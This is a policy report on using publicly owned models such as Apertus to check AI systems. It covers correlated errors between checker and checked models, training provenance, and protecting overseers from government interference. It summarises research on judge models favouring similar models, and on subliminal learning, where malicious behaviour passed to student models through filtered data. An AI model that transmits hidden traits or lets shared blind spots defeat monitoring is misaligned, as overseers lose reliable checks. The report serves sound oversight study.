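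Export law also threatens published weights less. The Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exempt software that is already widely available. Apertus comes from Switzerland, so an American order against a developer would not directly affect its release. Even if the US government restricted an American open-weight model, it could not easily delete copies from computers in other countries, though it could still persuade the developer not to publish a successor.

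However, having a model's files does not always bring the right to use them. Apertus has a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, but Meta's terms for Llama 4 deny companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. A European regulator could have the files and still doubt whether it may use them. It should check the licence before building a tool on any downloaded model.

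### Living with dependence

Full self-sufficiency is probably unattainable. American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. Europe also depends on foreign factories for chips it designs itself. The French company SiPearl designed Rhea1, a general-purpose processor for part of JUPITER, but relies on TSMC to manufacture it. If a government waited to build public computing until it could make every component at home, its overseers would spend many years using whatever private companies offered.

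A more realistic aim is to ensure that no single decision can stop an overseer's work. The overseer could use several suppliers, including at least one outside the jurisdiction of the government most likely to interfere. After the June order, French leaders called for more support for Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Using Mistral would give a French regulator some protection from Washington, but the regulator might also have to investigate Mistral, in which case a public model would be a better backup.

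Chinese open-weight models are another alternative. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does and that US export controls cannot restrict them. They would be a technically strong fallback, though any political bias in them would be hard to trace. The Chinese government might also stop their developers from publishing new versions.

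Storing model weights is the cheapest protection. An office should keep at least two copies, along with the software and settings it used to run them, because later software may not work with an old model. It should also practise using the stored model, so that staff find out which tasks this weaker model can handle before they have to rely on it. At €3 per GPU-hour, running the larger Apertus on four rented chips for a full day costs €288, so one practice day a month would cost about €3,500 a year.

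Contracts can reduce the risks of depending on closed models. An office could require several months' notice before a developer retires a version, the right to export its own data at any time, and help moving to another supplier. These terms would help in a commercial dispute, but no contract could have given Anthropic's customers notice of an order that took effect immediately.

Another possible term would require the developer to leave an encrypted copy of its weights in a data centre abroad, for use if the service stopped. This would be hard to arrange for a frontier model because companies would worry about theft and the US government might block the transfer or forbid the developer to release the key. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of technology that export law could control. For Mythos 5 and its successors, foreign overseers will probably have to keep negotiating with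 both the developer and the US government.

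## Whether a public model makes the same mistakes as the models it checks

A downloaded copy of Apertus protects an overseer against a developer withdrawing its model, but not against errors that both models make. In the SEC example, Anthropic drafts its filing with help from Claude, the analyst reads it with Claude, and both miss the same weak passage. Switching the analyst to Apertus would help only if Apertus caught some of the problems Claude misses. Public ownership does not ensure this, because public and private developers train on much of the same web text, and public developers also train on the outputs of companies' models.

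### What error correlation means

Suppose 1,000 filings each contain one misleading claim, and two models each miss 100 of these claims, or 10%. If their errors are independent, the second model misses 10% of the 100 claims that the first missed. That leaves 10 claims, or 1%, that neither model finds.

Error correlation measures how far the real overlap differs from this. For two models with the same miss rate, it is 0 when one model's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same claims. If both miss a share p of the problems and their error correlation is ρ, then:

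P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap, which reaches its maximum of p(1 − p) when the models share every miss and the two terms add up to p. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the total overlap is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so both models miss the same 64 of the 1,000 claims. The second model is still 90% accurate, but it catches only 36 of the first model's 100 misses, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

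### How alike existing models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score for multiple-choice tests called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer, taking into account the probability each gives to each option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would by chance both be right on 81% and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.46. A score of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

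Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains some of this, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model ranked a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model, rating them 71% and 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

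Mistakes also overlap more among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that an unusual internal design may not be enough to prevent it. This makes it less likely that a European public laboratory could avoid shared errors simply by designing its models differently.

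*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and by 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on Hugging Face, raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more even after the researchers allowed for these factors, so choosing a model from another company gives only limited protection. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong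 answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

The figures in the table probably overstate the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unconnected test-takers would pick the same wrong option more often than if they chose at random. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and on those questions accurate models may agree because they are right.

In a third dataset, which is closer to office work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That is close to the 0.6 in the filing example, though odd human ratings could account for some of the correlation, because each one would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

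### Asking several models at once

An overseer might hope that a large panel of models would cancel out the errors of each. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average error correlation of 0.21. They estimate that the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges, which matches a standard formula for n judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

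At a correlation of 0.21, the two models in the filing example would both miss 29 claims in 1,000. That is far fewer than 64, but almost three times the 10 expected if their errors were independent. However, Hossain and colleagues found a stronger dependence between the errors of highly accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation had ignored shared errors.

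*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even worse result, with nine judges equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones. The best judge did better alone than the whole panel did by majority vote, because the other judges' votes were weaker and largely repeated each other.

Changing the type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two "decision models", a different kind of AI judge, and finds that they were often wrong in the same places. Switching to each vendor's more advanced model did not remove the overlap. Possible causes include similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, and marking conventions that the human raters never wrote down. An audit office could write down its own conventions before attributing errors to the models.

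### Outside models in Apertus's training

A public model can pick up a company model's tendencies from AI-written text on the web, from training on the company model's answers, and from distillation. Web text is the hardest of these to trace. People have published a lot of AI-written text since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, usually without labelling it, so anyone who has collected web pages since then has probably collected some of it.

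Developers also add machine-made text on purpose. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used SYNTH, a dataset of AI-generated text, and FineTranslations, a collection of machine translations. In the first two stages of the new training, SYNTH made up 0.7% of the text-only data and FineTranslations made up 2.8%. In the third stage, the team dropped SYNTH and raised the share of translations to 5.9%.

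Companies' models had a larger role when the team taught Apertus 1.5 to act as an assistant. The table lists their main contributions to the text training.

| Part of the training | What outside models did |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and instructions | Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote worked reasoning |
| Safety examples | A version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote new answers, and Qwen3 checked them |
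| Conversations in several languages | GPT-OSS, MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3.5 rewrote answers |
| Long conversations with changing instructions | MiniMax-M2.5 wrote them, and Qwen3 checked them |
| Better and worse answers, fixed set (larger model only) | A pool of 24 models wrote answers, and Qwen3 scored them |
| Better and worse answers, during training | Apertus wrote answers, and Qwen3.6 scored them |
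| Swiss AI Charter (smaller model only) | Qwen3.6 wrote feedback on Apertus's answers |

The models named in the table have open weights, but OpenAI and Google, which made two of them, also sell closed models that an overseer might want to check. Judging by its name, one set of audio examples, AudioMCQ GeminiCoT, contains reasoning by Google's closed Gemini model. Only about 13,800 of the 3.7 million text examples were safety examples, but they helped teach Apertus which requests to refuse. If Apertus graded OpenAI's models on their refusals, its grades might reflect OpenAI's view of what is dangerous.

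Alibaba's Qwen models may have had the widest influence on Apertus, because they judged answers at several stages. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so rewarding the answers Qwen preferred could plausibly have made Apertus more like Qwen. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

The team also tested having Apertus criticise its own answers in the charter stage. This made the model follow the charter better than Qwen's feedback did, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4%, but it lowered mathematics scores by roughly 3%, so the team chose Qwen. That was reasonable for a general assistant, but a court might have accepted slightly worse mathematics to remove one outside influence.

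The multilingual conversations show how easily one model's habits pass to another. Some answers in the original dataset still named EuroLLM, the European public model, as the assistant. The Swiss team replaced these with answers that three companies' models (GPT-OSS, MiniMax and Qwen) wrote under Apertus's name.

Apertus's documentation cannot show what those outside models learned from other models. If one of them was trained on Claude's answers, it could have passed some of Claude's habits on to Apertus.

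### Who taught Apertus Mini

Apertus Mini is a set of compact models for phones and other small machines. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) describe training models with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to imitate a public model, the first 8-billion-parameter Apertus. They call the new models Apertus-v1.1, but these appear to be Apertus Mini, since a demonstration listed by AI Tinkerers, a network for developers, gives the same three sizes under that name.

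The researchers ran about 1.7 trillion tokens of Apertus's training text through the teacher. At each position, they stored the teacher's 256 most probable next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained the small models mostly to reproduce these probabilities, with a 10% weight on predicting the token that actually came next. The small models later went through Apertus's original training on example conversations, so they may still have picked up tendencies from outside models.

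Panferov and colleagues call the performance profile of the small Apertus Mini models "extremely similar" to that of their teacher, Apertus. Apertus Mini is therefore a cheap substitute for Apertus but probably a poor independent check on it, even though both are public.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published fuller results in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

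In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that broke the number format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful behaviour was also passed on this way. The researchers trained another teacher on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student model trained on the remaining output still gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in the control groups.

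The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two models start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject will, except in rare cases, move the student's weights partly in the direction of the teacher's step. By this reasoning, Apertus would be fairly safe from hidden traits in Qwen's or Kimi's answers, because the Swiss team trained it from scratch.

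Later studies disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must start out alike, because otherwise the same hidden patterns would not correspond to the same traits in both. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that traits could pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs.

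The effect was much weaker between different models when students learned from generated numbers. When teachers and students came from the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

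*Beyond Owls* (2026) also finds that a student model can partly learn an arbitrary mathematical function from a teacher model's unrelated word lists, but the effect was substantial only when the student had access to the teacher's next-token probabilities.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded when they changed the model's standing instructions. Tang and colleagues did produce it when training all the weights, so the question remains open. Most of their detailed experiments tested preferences for animals in very small models, which is very different from testing whether Apertus would overlook accounting fraud.

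The outside models in the table above gave Apertus written answers, scores and feedback. The Swiss team did not train it to match their output probabilities, so hidden transfer was probably slight. Copying mistakes that are visible in the text seems a bigger risk. For example, if Kimi's worked solution to a tax problem applied the wrong rule, Apertus could learn that rule.

### Tracing shared errors in open data

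An overseer needs cases with known answers to find the errors two models share, because open training data alone do not reveal them. Suppose an SEC analyst finds that Apertus and Claude both accept filings that present one exceptional month's sales, multiplied by 12, as annual revenue. As in the tenancy example, the analyst could then search Apertus's published data for the source of the error and run the same filings through the versions of Apertus saved during training.

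If Apertus began to accept the inflated figures only after the final preference training, the answers Qwen had rewarded would be an obvious possible cause. A researcher could test this by repeating the part of that stage in which Qwen3.6 scored new answers, using a different model as the judge. For the larger Apertus model, that part ran on 144 computing nodes for less than 12 hours. With four chips per node, that is at most 6,912 GPU-hours, or about €21,000 at €3 per GPU-hour. If the retrained model rejected the inflated figures, the original judge was probably at least part of the cause.

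The search might show where Apertus learned to accept the figures, but not whether Claude learned it from the same source. Publishing the data could also make models more alike, because companies can train on it too. For an overseer, being able to trace and correct an error is probably worth that risk.

### When a weaker checker finds more

Apertus is much less capable than the leading closed models, and capable models tend to make similar mistakes. A weak public model might therefore be more useful as a second checker than its test scores suggest. For two checkers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

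P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first model again misses 10% of 1,000 misleading claims, and the overseer can add one of three other models. The miss rates and correlations are invented.

| Second model | Its own miss rate | Error correlation with the first | Claims that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and similar | 8% | 0.6 | 57 |
| Weaker and less similar | 20% | 0.1 | 32 |
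| Very weak and less similar | 50% | 0.1 | 65 |

The model that misses 20% of claims is the best addition, although on its own it misses more than twice as many as the strong one. It remains the best choice as long as its correlation with the first model stays below about 0.31. But if a model misses half the claims, making different mistakes from the first model does not make up for it.

Goel and colleagues found some evidence that a small model can know things a larger one does not. They trained stronger models on answers from smaller models that had specialised in a task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had been less alike at the start. The researchers did not test whether the smaller model would catch the larger model's mistakes in an audit.

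Catching the extra misleading claims would take staff time. Suppose the filings also contain 9,000 sound claims, and the weaker model wrongly flags 10% of them while the strong one flags 3%. Staff would have to read up to 630 more claims to find 25 more misleading ones. At five minutes per claim, each extra misleading claim would take about two hours to find. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the misleading claims are, which could range from rounding errors to fraud.

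Whether a second model helps also depends on how an office combines the results. If staff read everything that either model flags, adding a second model cannot remove anything the first one flagged. In a majority vote among several models, weak ones can outvote the one that is right, as in the panel of nine. Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method before applying it to new cases.

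A weak model can also grade a stronger one too harshly. Kim and colleagues found that judge models underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark correct answers wrong when they would have answered differently. Apertus might therefore report many errors in a closed model's answers when Apertus itself was wrong.

### Measuring Apertus's overlap with closed models

It is unknown whether Apertus is closer to the second or the third row of the table above. Goel, Kim and their colleagues published their studies before Apertus existed, and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. No one appears to have measured and published how much Apertus's errors overlap with those of the leading closed models on real oversight work.

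An audit office or securities regulator could run the experiment with its own records. It might mix 2,000 old filings in which investigators later established that a claim was misleading with 2,000 that held up. The files should include unpublished working papers where possible, so that no model has seen the answers in training. Two staff members would mark the problems independently and then settle their disagreements, because a mistake in the answer key would look like an error shared by every model.

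The office would then give the same files and instructions to Apertus, to current closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to Qwen, whose judgements helped to train Apertus. If Claude missed 200 of the misleading claims, the office could estimate the share that Apertus also missed to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish the 64% in the first example from the 10% expected if errors were independent. The office should report each type of problem separately, since the average share of errors in common could be low even if every model missed one kind of fraud.

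A second round could follow the SEC example more closely. Claude would draft new filings from facts that include some awkward ones, and the office would check which models detected when a draft left those facts out or made them sound better.

Running the models would cost little, but marking the 4,000 files would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work, if two reviewers each spent an hour on every file. Several regulators could share the task and use the results for years. They would need to keep the files secret. They would also need to retest each new version of Apertus, because further training on companies' models could change which mistakes it shares with those models.

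## Whether state-owned infrastructure is independent of the government

Regulators who pooled old files to test Apertus would need a computer, and a public one would be the obvious choice. That works well while the files concern private companies, but if an audit office added cases of fraud in a ministry's contracts, the government paying for the computer could itself be under investigation. Courts, auditors and researchers have to check the state as well as companies, so they need to know what a government could do to a public tool that caused it trouble.

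### Five routes of interference

Suppose a national audit office uses a public laboratory's model to search a defence ministry's contracts for inflated prices. The government could cut the laboratory's budget, replace its director with someone more cooperative, or make rules about the model's outputs. If the laboratory runs the model on its own machines, officials might also obtain the audit office's queries, and a search for payments to companies owned by the minister's relatives would reveal the investigation. The government could also delay the audit's completion until after the next election by having the laboratory run government projects first.

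Most of these steps are ordinary uses of a government's powers, and budgets often change for other reasons, so deliberate obstruction is hard to prove. In August 2024 Britain's new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It revived the largest project, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, in June 2025. An auditor who had planned to use those machines would have lost them, even though nobody was trying to stop an audit.

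Funding can also depend on the subject of the research. In April 2025 NSF, the agency that leads NAIRR, began ending grants that no longer fitted its priorities. Within weeks it had ended more than 1,000, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation. NSF said it would not support work against misinformation if that work could be used to restrict protected speech. A team that wanted to measure how often chatbots mislead voters might well have decided not to apply. Congress may reject the deep cut that the government wants for NSF in 2027, but researchers planning five years of model tests cannot count on that.

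A fixed term does not necessarily protect the person in charge. The law gives NSF's director a six-year term but lets the president end it early. The director at the time of the grant terminations resigned that month, more than a year before the term ended.

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" is the clearest American example of a rule on what models may say. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and stay ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology a model should not favour. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their models' standing instructions and other documents.

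A government or a court can reasonably want a neutral model, but the government of the day decides what counts as neutral. An inspector investigating discrimination by a public employer needs a model that discusses the subject plainly, and a supplier afraid of losing its contract might make the model evasive. The order covers only executive agencies, so federal courts may buy other models, and companies may sell different versions to other customers. But a government that owned the laboratory would not need a purchasing rule, because it could tell the staff what to change. Sitaraman and Parek observe that state-corporate fusion, the Chinese approach, lets a government directly control AI development at every layer of supply.

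There is weaker evidence that government projects get priority. The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Bruch reports that when NAIRR's operations centre launched the following September, its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said it was specifically aligned with the mission. The centre would contribute by giving researchers across the country computing, data and training. Nothing in the announcement suggests that government projects would be served ahead of others. But NSF will review the centre's funding after two years, so its leaders have a reason to show progress on the president's priorities, and auditing a federal agency's own AI would do little to help them do that.

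### The Hesse judges' case

Access to users' documents led to a long legal dispute in the German state of Hesse. The state had moved much of its courts' computing to the Hessian Centre for Data Processing (HZD), an agency within the state's finance administration. The HZD ran the judges' email and internet access, distributed their software and provided technical support. The judges' documents stayed on servers at the courts, but the HZD's administrators could technically open any of them, including draft judgments and private notes.

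The administrators had no legal right to read these documents, and the system logged their access and any deletion of a log. However, *IT-Outsourcing für die Justiz*, by Süptitz and Eymann, reports that HZD staff had improperly passed on the password for this access and that it had reached outside contractors.

Several presiding judges sued because they feared that officials could read their documents and build profiles of how they worked. They argued that the mere possibility of unnoticed monitoring was unlawful, and they wanted the justice minister to ensure that only people answerable to the justice system administered the network. In a tax case, for example, a judge could be drafting a ruling against one of Hesse's tax offices on a network run by the HZD, which belongs to the same administration as the tax offices.

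The first court rejected the claim in 2008. In April 2010 the appeal court also allowed the arrangement, but only under conditions:

- Administrators may open a judge's documents only when running the system requires it, and the judge must be told.
- The HZD may not pass the documents to the authorities that supervise it.
- It may not store or pass on metadata about them, such as when a judge edited a draft. Records of internet use are exempt.
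- Rules must govern who receives administrators' passwords, and the affected judges must learn of any improper sharing.
- The justice ministry must check compliance regularly, with elected representatives of the judges as equal partners.

The court allowed exceptions where there was a concrete suspicion of misuse.

The Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2011. It held that a network does not violate judicial independence merely because someone could use it to inspect judges' work. There has to be a concrete reason to expect such inspection, and it found none. The court took the conditions into account but did not decide whether they were necessary, because the Hessian authorities had not challenged them.

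According to Sanders's *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten Los 1 für die Regierungskommission „Mehr Sicherheit für Nordrhein-Westfalen“*, a legal opinion for another German state, the Federal Constitutional Court declined in January 2013 to take up a complaint from the last of the judges still in office. The court accepted that the executive could violate judicial independence if a level-headed judge stopped using the equipment because they felt watched and could not control the monitoring. But it saw no reason for that fear in Hesse, where the administrators were forbidden to pass documents on and appeared to obey.

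Süptitz and Eymann report that some legal writers find this too pragmatic. They argue that data protection law restricts social networks without requiring evidence of abuse, so judges should not have to wait for such evidence either. The leaked password strengthens this objection, since a judge would struggle to find out what an outsider had read. But a standard that ruled out every theoretical risk would also rule out most shared computing, including a public supercomputer.

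### Who checks the administrators

Hesse responded with a law that took effect in 2012. It gave the justice ministry authority over the HZD's work for the courts and created an IT office to check security. A commission that includes judges, prosecutors and senior court officers takes part in the checks. But the judges do not control the office's budget, which is a chapter of the justice ministry's budget plan, the *Landeshaushaltsplan für das Haushaltsjahr 2012*. This is typical of Germany, where judges are independent but courts belong administratively to the executive, as the former Hessian judge Kannenberg explains.

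Schleswig-Holstein's government proposed a similar system. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines IT-Gesetzes für die Justiz des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2015) provides for a commission of seven, including one judge from each of the state's five branches of courts. Members could take up to 20 working days of paid training per term, and the commission's office would need at most half a full-time post. The government rejected a separate IT service for the courts because it could not find the posts during staff cuts and would lose the savings from a shared one.

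The bill generally bars administrators from reading or passing on judges' documents, but it allows exceptions for official supervision of judges. The exceptions can cover documents from a pending case if supervision is impossible without them. A ministry could presumably misuse this provision by claiming that it cannot supervise judges without the documents.

Bavaria extends this kind of protection to private suppliers. Its justice ministry has given some of the courts' data processing to a tax-office data centre and private firms, and an IT council monitors the safeguards for judges at both.

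### A court that uses a ministry's language model

The Hesse rulings long predate ChatGPT, but much of their reasoning would apply to a language model run by a justice ministry. A judge who asks the model for the weakest points in the state's evidence reveals how they are likely to rule, so the query and answer are as sensitive as a draft judgment. Metadata is just as sensitive, since 40 queries about one witness would show whom the judge doubts. To follow the appeal court's conditions, the ministry should keep supervisors from seeing the content or metadata and tell judges whenever an administrator reads either. Deleting queries after each session would be safer still.

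These conditions deal with officials watching judges, but a language model could also influence what judges think. Suppose the ministry gives the model a standing instruction to begin summaries of asylum cases with the authorities' account and keep the applicant's short. The judge might then see a weaker case than the applicant had made, even though nobody had opened the judge's documents. Electronic files had already raised a milder version of this problem. Berlit (2012), in *Richterliche Unabhängigkeit und elektronische Akte*, discusses their effect on judges' ability to process information as well as their use to monitor judges.

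Sanders considers a similar risk in compulsory training for judges. If a party with a particular worldview took over a justice ministry, it might use the courses to promote its views. She thinks judges would normally resist, because they can weigh a lecturer's arguments for themselves. That defence is weaker against a language model, because judges cannot weigh an argument that the model's summary has left out.

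Under a 2018 decision by Germany's Constitutional Court, a court first identifies a danger to judicial decision-making, then assesses how serious it is, and finally asks whether the reasons for creating it are strong enough. Faster asylum proceedings might justify a summary tool whose instructions judges can read, but hardly one with secret instructions.

A judge probably could not insist on a different model. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against a judge who wanted paper printouts from an electronic company register, and held that judges are not entitled to all the equipment they consider necessary. But in a 1994 case about a court's telephone system, the Federal Court of Justice accepted a three-way calling function partly because nobody had to use it. By analogy, an optional model would be easier to defend than a compulsory one, although a judge with 300 open cases may find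 even an optional tool hard to refuse.

The court would therefore need a way to detect steering. Before each update, its IT commission could run 400 closed asylum files through the old and new versions. If the old version omitted the applicant's main argument in 12 summaries and the new one in 48, the commission should block the update until someone found the cause. It would need the power to block updates, because a right to inspect the system afterwards would not protect the first applicants affected.

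Sanders notes that German authorities must also protect judges from private influence. A ministry that replaced its own model with a commercial one would therefore still have to make sure that the supplier could not steer judges.

### The accountability argument

Supporters of public AI accept that governments abuse power. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Alex Pascal recall that US agencies spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI, but argue that, unlike companies, it is democratically accountable. Legislators vote on a public laboratory's budget, citizens can request documents under freedom of information laws, and voters can replace the government. Schneier and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Ash Center, ask for "proper political oversight and public participation"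 in how public AI is run.

Political oversight can help or hinder an audit office. A parliamentary majority can ask a laboratory to explain a suspicious change to its model, but it can also cut the laboratory's budget after an embarrassing audit. In many countries, that majority supports the government under audit.

Elections are also an imprecise check, because voters choose a government for its policies on taxes, health care and much else, and few will know that a laboratory changed its model. Some of the people who most need a fair court, such as asylum seekers, cannot vote.

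Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US federal agency for the instructions it gave a model, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. Nobody has a comparable general right to OpenAI's internal documents. But agencies often miss the deadline and can withhold internal deliberations, and the Act does not cover courts.

The Hesse case is better evidence for public accountability than elections are. The judges took the state to court and won rights to be informed and to take part in inspections, without having to persuade voters to care about computer administration. But the case lasted so long that only one of them was still a judge at the end.

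These rights also did not depend on public ownership, as Bavaria's rules for private firms show. They came from the state's duty to protect judges, whoever ran the computers. A university researcher or a newsroom might have no such right against a ministry or a company. Supporters of public AI are right that governments can be held accountable for it, but overseers need specific rules that they can enforce without the government's consent.

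### Protective designs

The table rates how well five designs would protect an overseer from each kind of interference by its own government.

| Design | Budget cuts | Appointments | Rules on answers | Access to queries | Priority for government projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year statutory funding | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Control by the judiciary | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
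| Universities as operators | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Treaty organisation | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Overseer's own copy of open weights | Partly | For existing copies | For existing copies | Yes | Yes |

The law that created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis lets it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit, without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the limit by almost half. Guaranteed funding is therefore of little use if the government appoints a director who doesn't want it, and a new majority can change the law. Still, changing a law takes more effort than leaving the funding out of an annual budget.

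Judicial control comes closest to what the Hessian judges wanted. The Administrative Office of the US Courts runs the federal courts' electronic filing system under the supervision of a conference of judges. The executive does not appoint its director, and the president must pass the courts' budget request to Congress unchanged, though Congress can refuse the money. Court administrators can also monitor judges. In 2001, judges in the western United States had monitoring software switched off for about a week because the Administrative Office was using it to track internet use in the courts. Sanders notes that judicial independence in Germany also protects judges from court administrators, so elected judges should take part in the checks even when the courts own the machines. An audit office would need a similar arrangement.

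Universities already run many public AI computers. Sitaraman and Parek find that research networks largely set their own rules for distributing money and designing computing centres. New York's Empire AI is an example of mild government influence. The state put the computer at the University at Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, which suited the state's clean-energy goals and brought investment to a region far from New York City. The choice of site need not affect anyone's research. A university can refuse an official's informal request for a user's logs, but it must obey a court order.

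A government can put pressure on a university through its other grants. In the summer of 2025, NSF suspended about 300 grants to the University of California, Los Angeles during a wider dispute with the government over alleged antisemitism and admissions. In August, a federal judge ordered NSF to restore them. The San Diego centre that leads NAIRR's operations belongs to the same university system. A university might hesitate to host an audit that embarrassed the government if it could lose hundreds of unrelated grants.

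A treaty organisation spreads this risk across several governments. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has 23 member states, runs supercomputers in Italy and develops AI forecasting models. If a state that paid 15% of such an organisation's budget withdrew, the others could replace the money by raising their contributions by about 18%. Such treaties usually also protect the organisation's files from searches by the host country. No member could appoint the director alone, which is also the rule at CERN. But weather forecasts rarely embarrass a government. Members might also agree to keep auditors away from something they all wanted to hide, such as a joint weapons programme. A treaty gives limited protection from governments outside it. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor, for example, lost an email account after American sanctions.

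Overseers can protect themselves most directly by keeping their own copy of an open model. Bajour, the Basel newsroom, runs Apertus locally, so politicians cannot read its queries through a state data centre or delay its searches in favour of other projects. The newsroom could also keep its current version if a government changed the model's rules. An audit office could do the same, but would still depend on parliament for its machines and staff.

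Keeping a local copy of a model does not protect an office from changes in the next version. A government could influence that version's training data or standing instructions before its release, and the change might be too subtle to notice in everyday use. Besides repeating its own tests, an office that uses a fully open model should compare the published data and instructions with those of the previous version. It should keep the old version if the new one begins to miss problems that embarrass the government.
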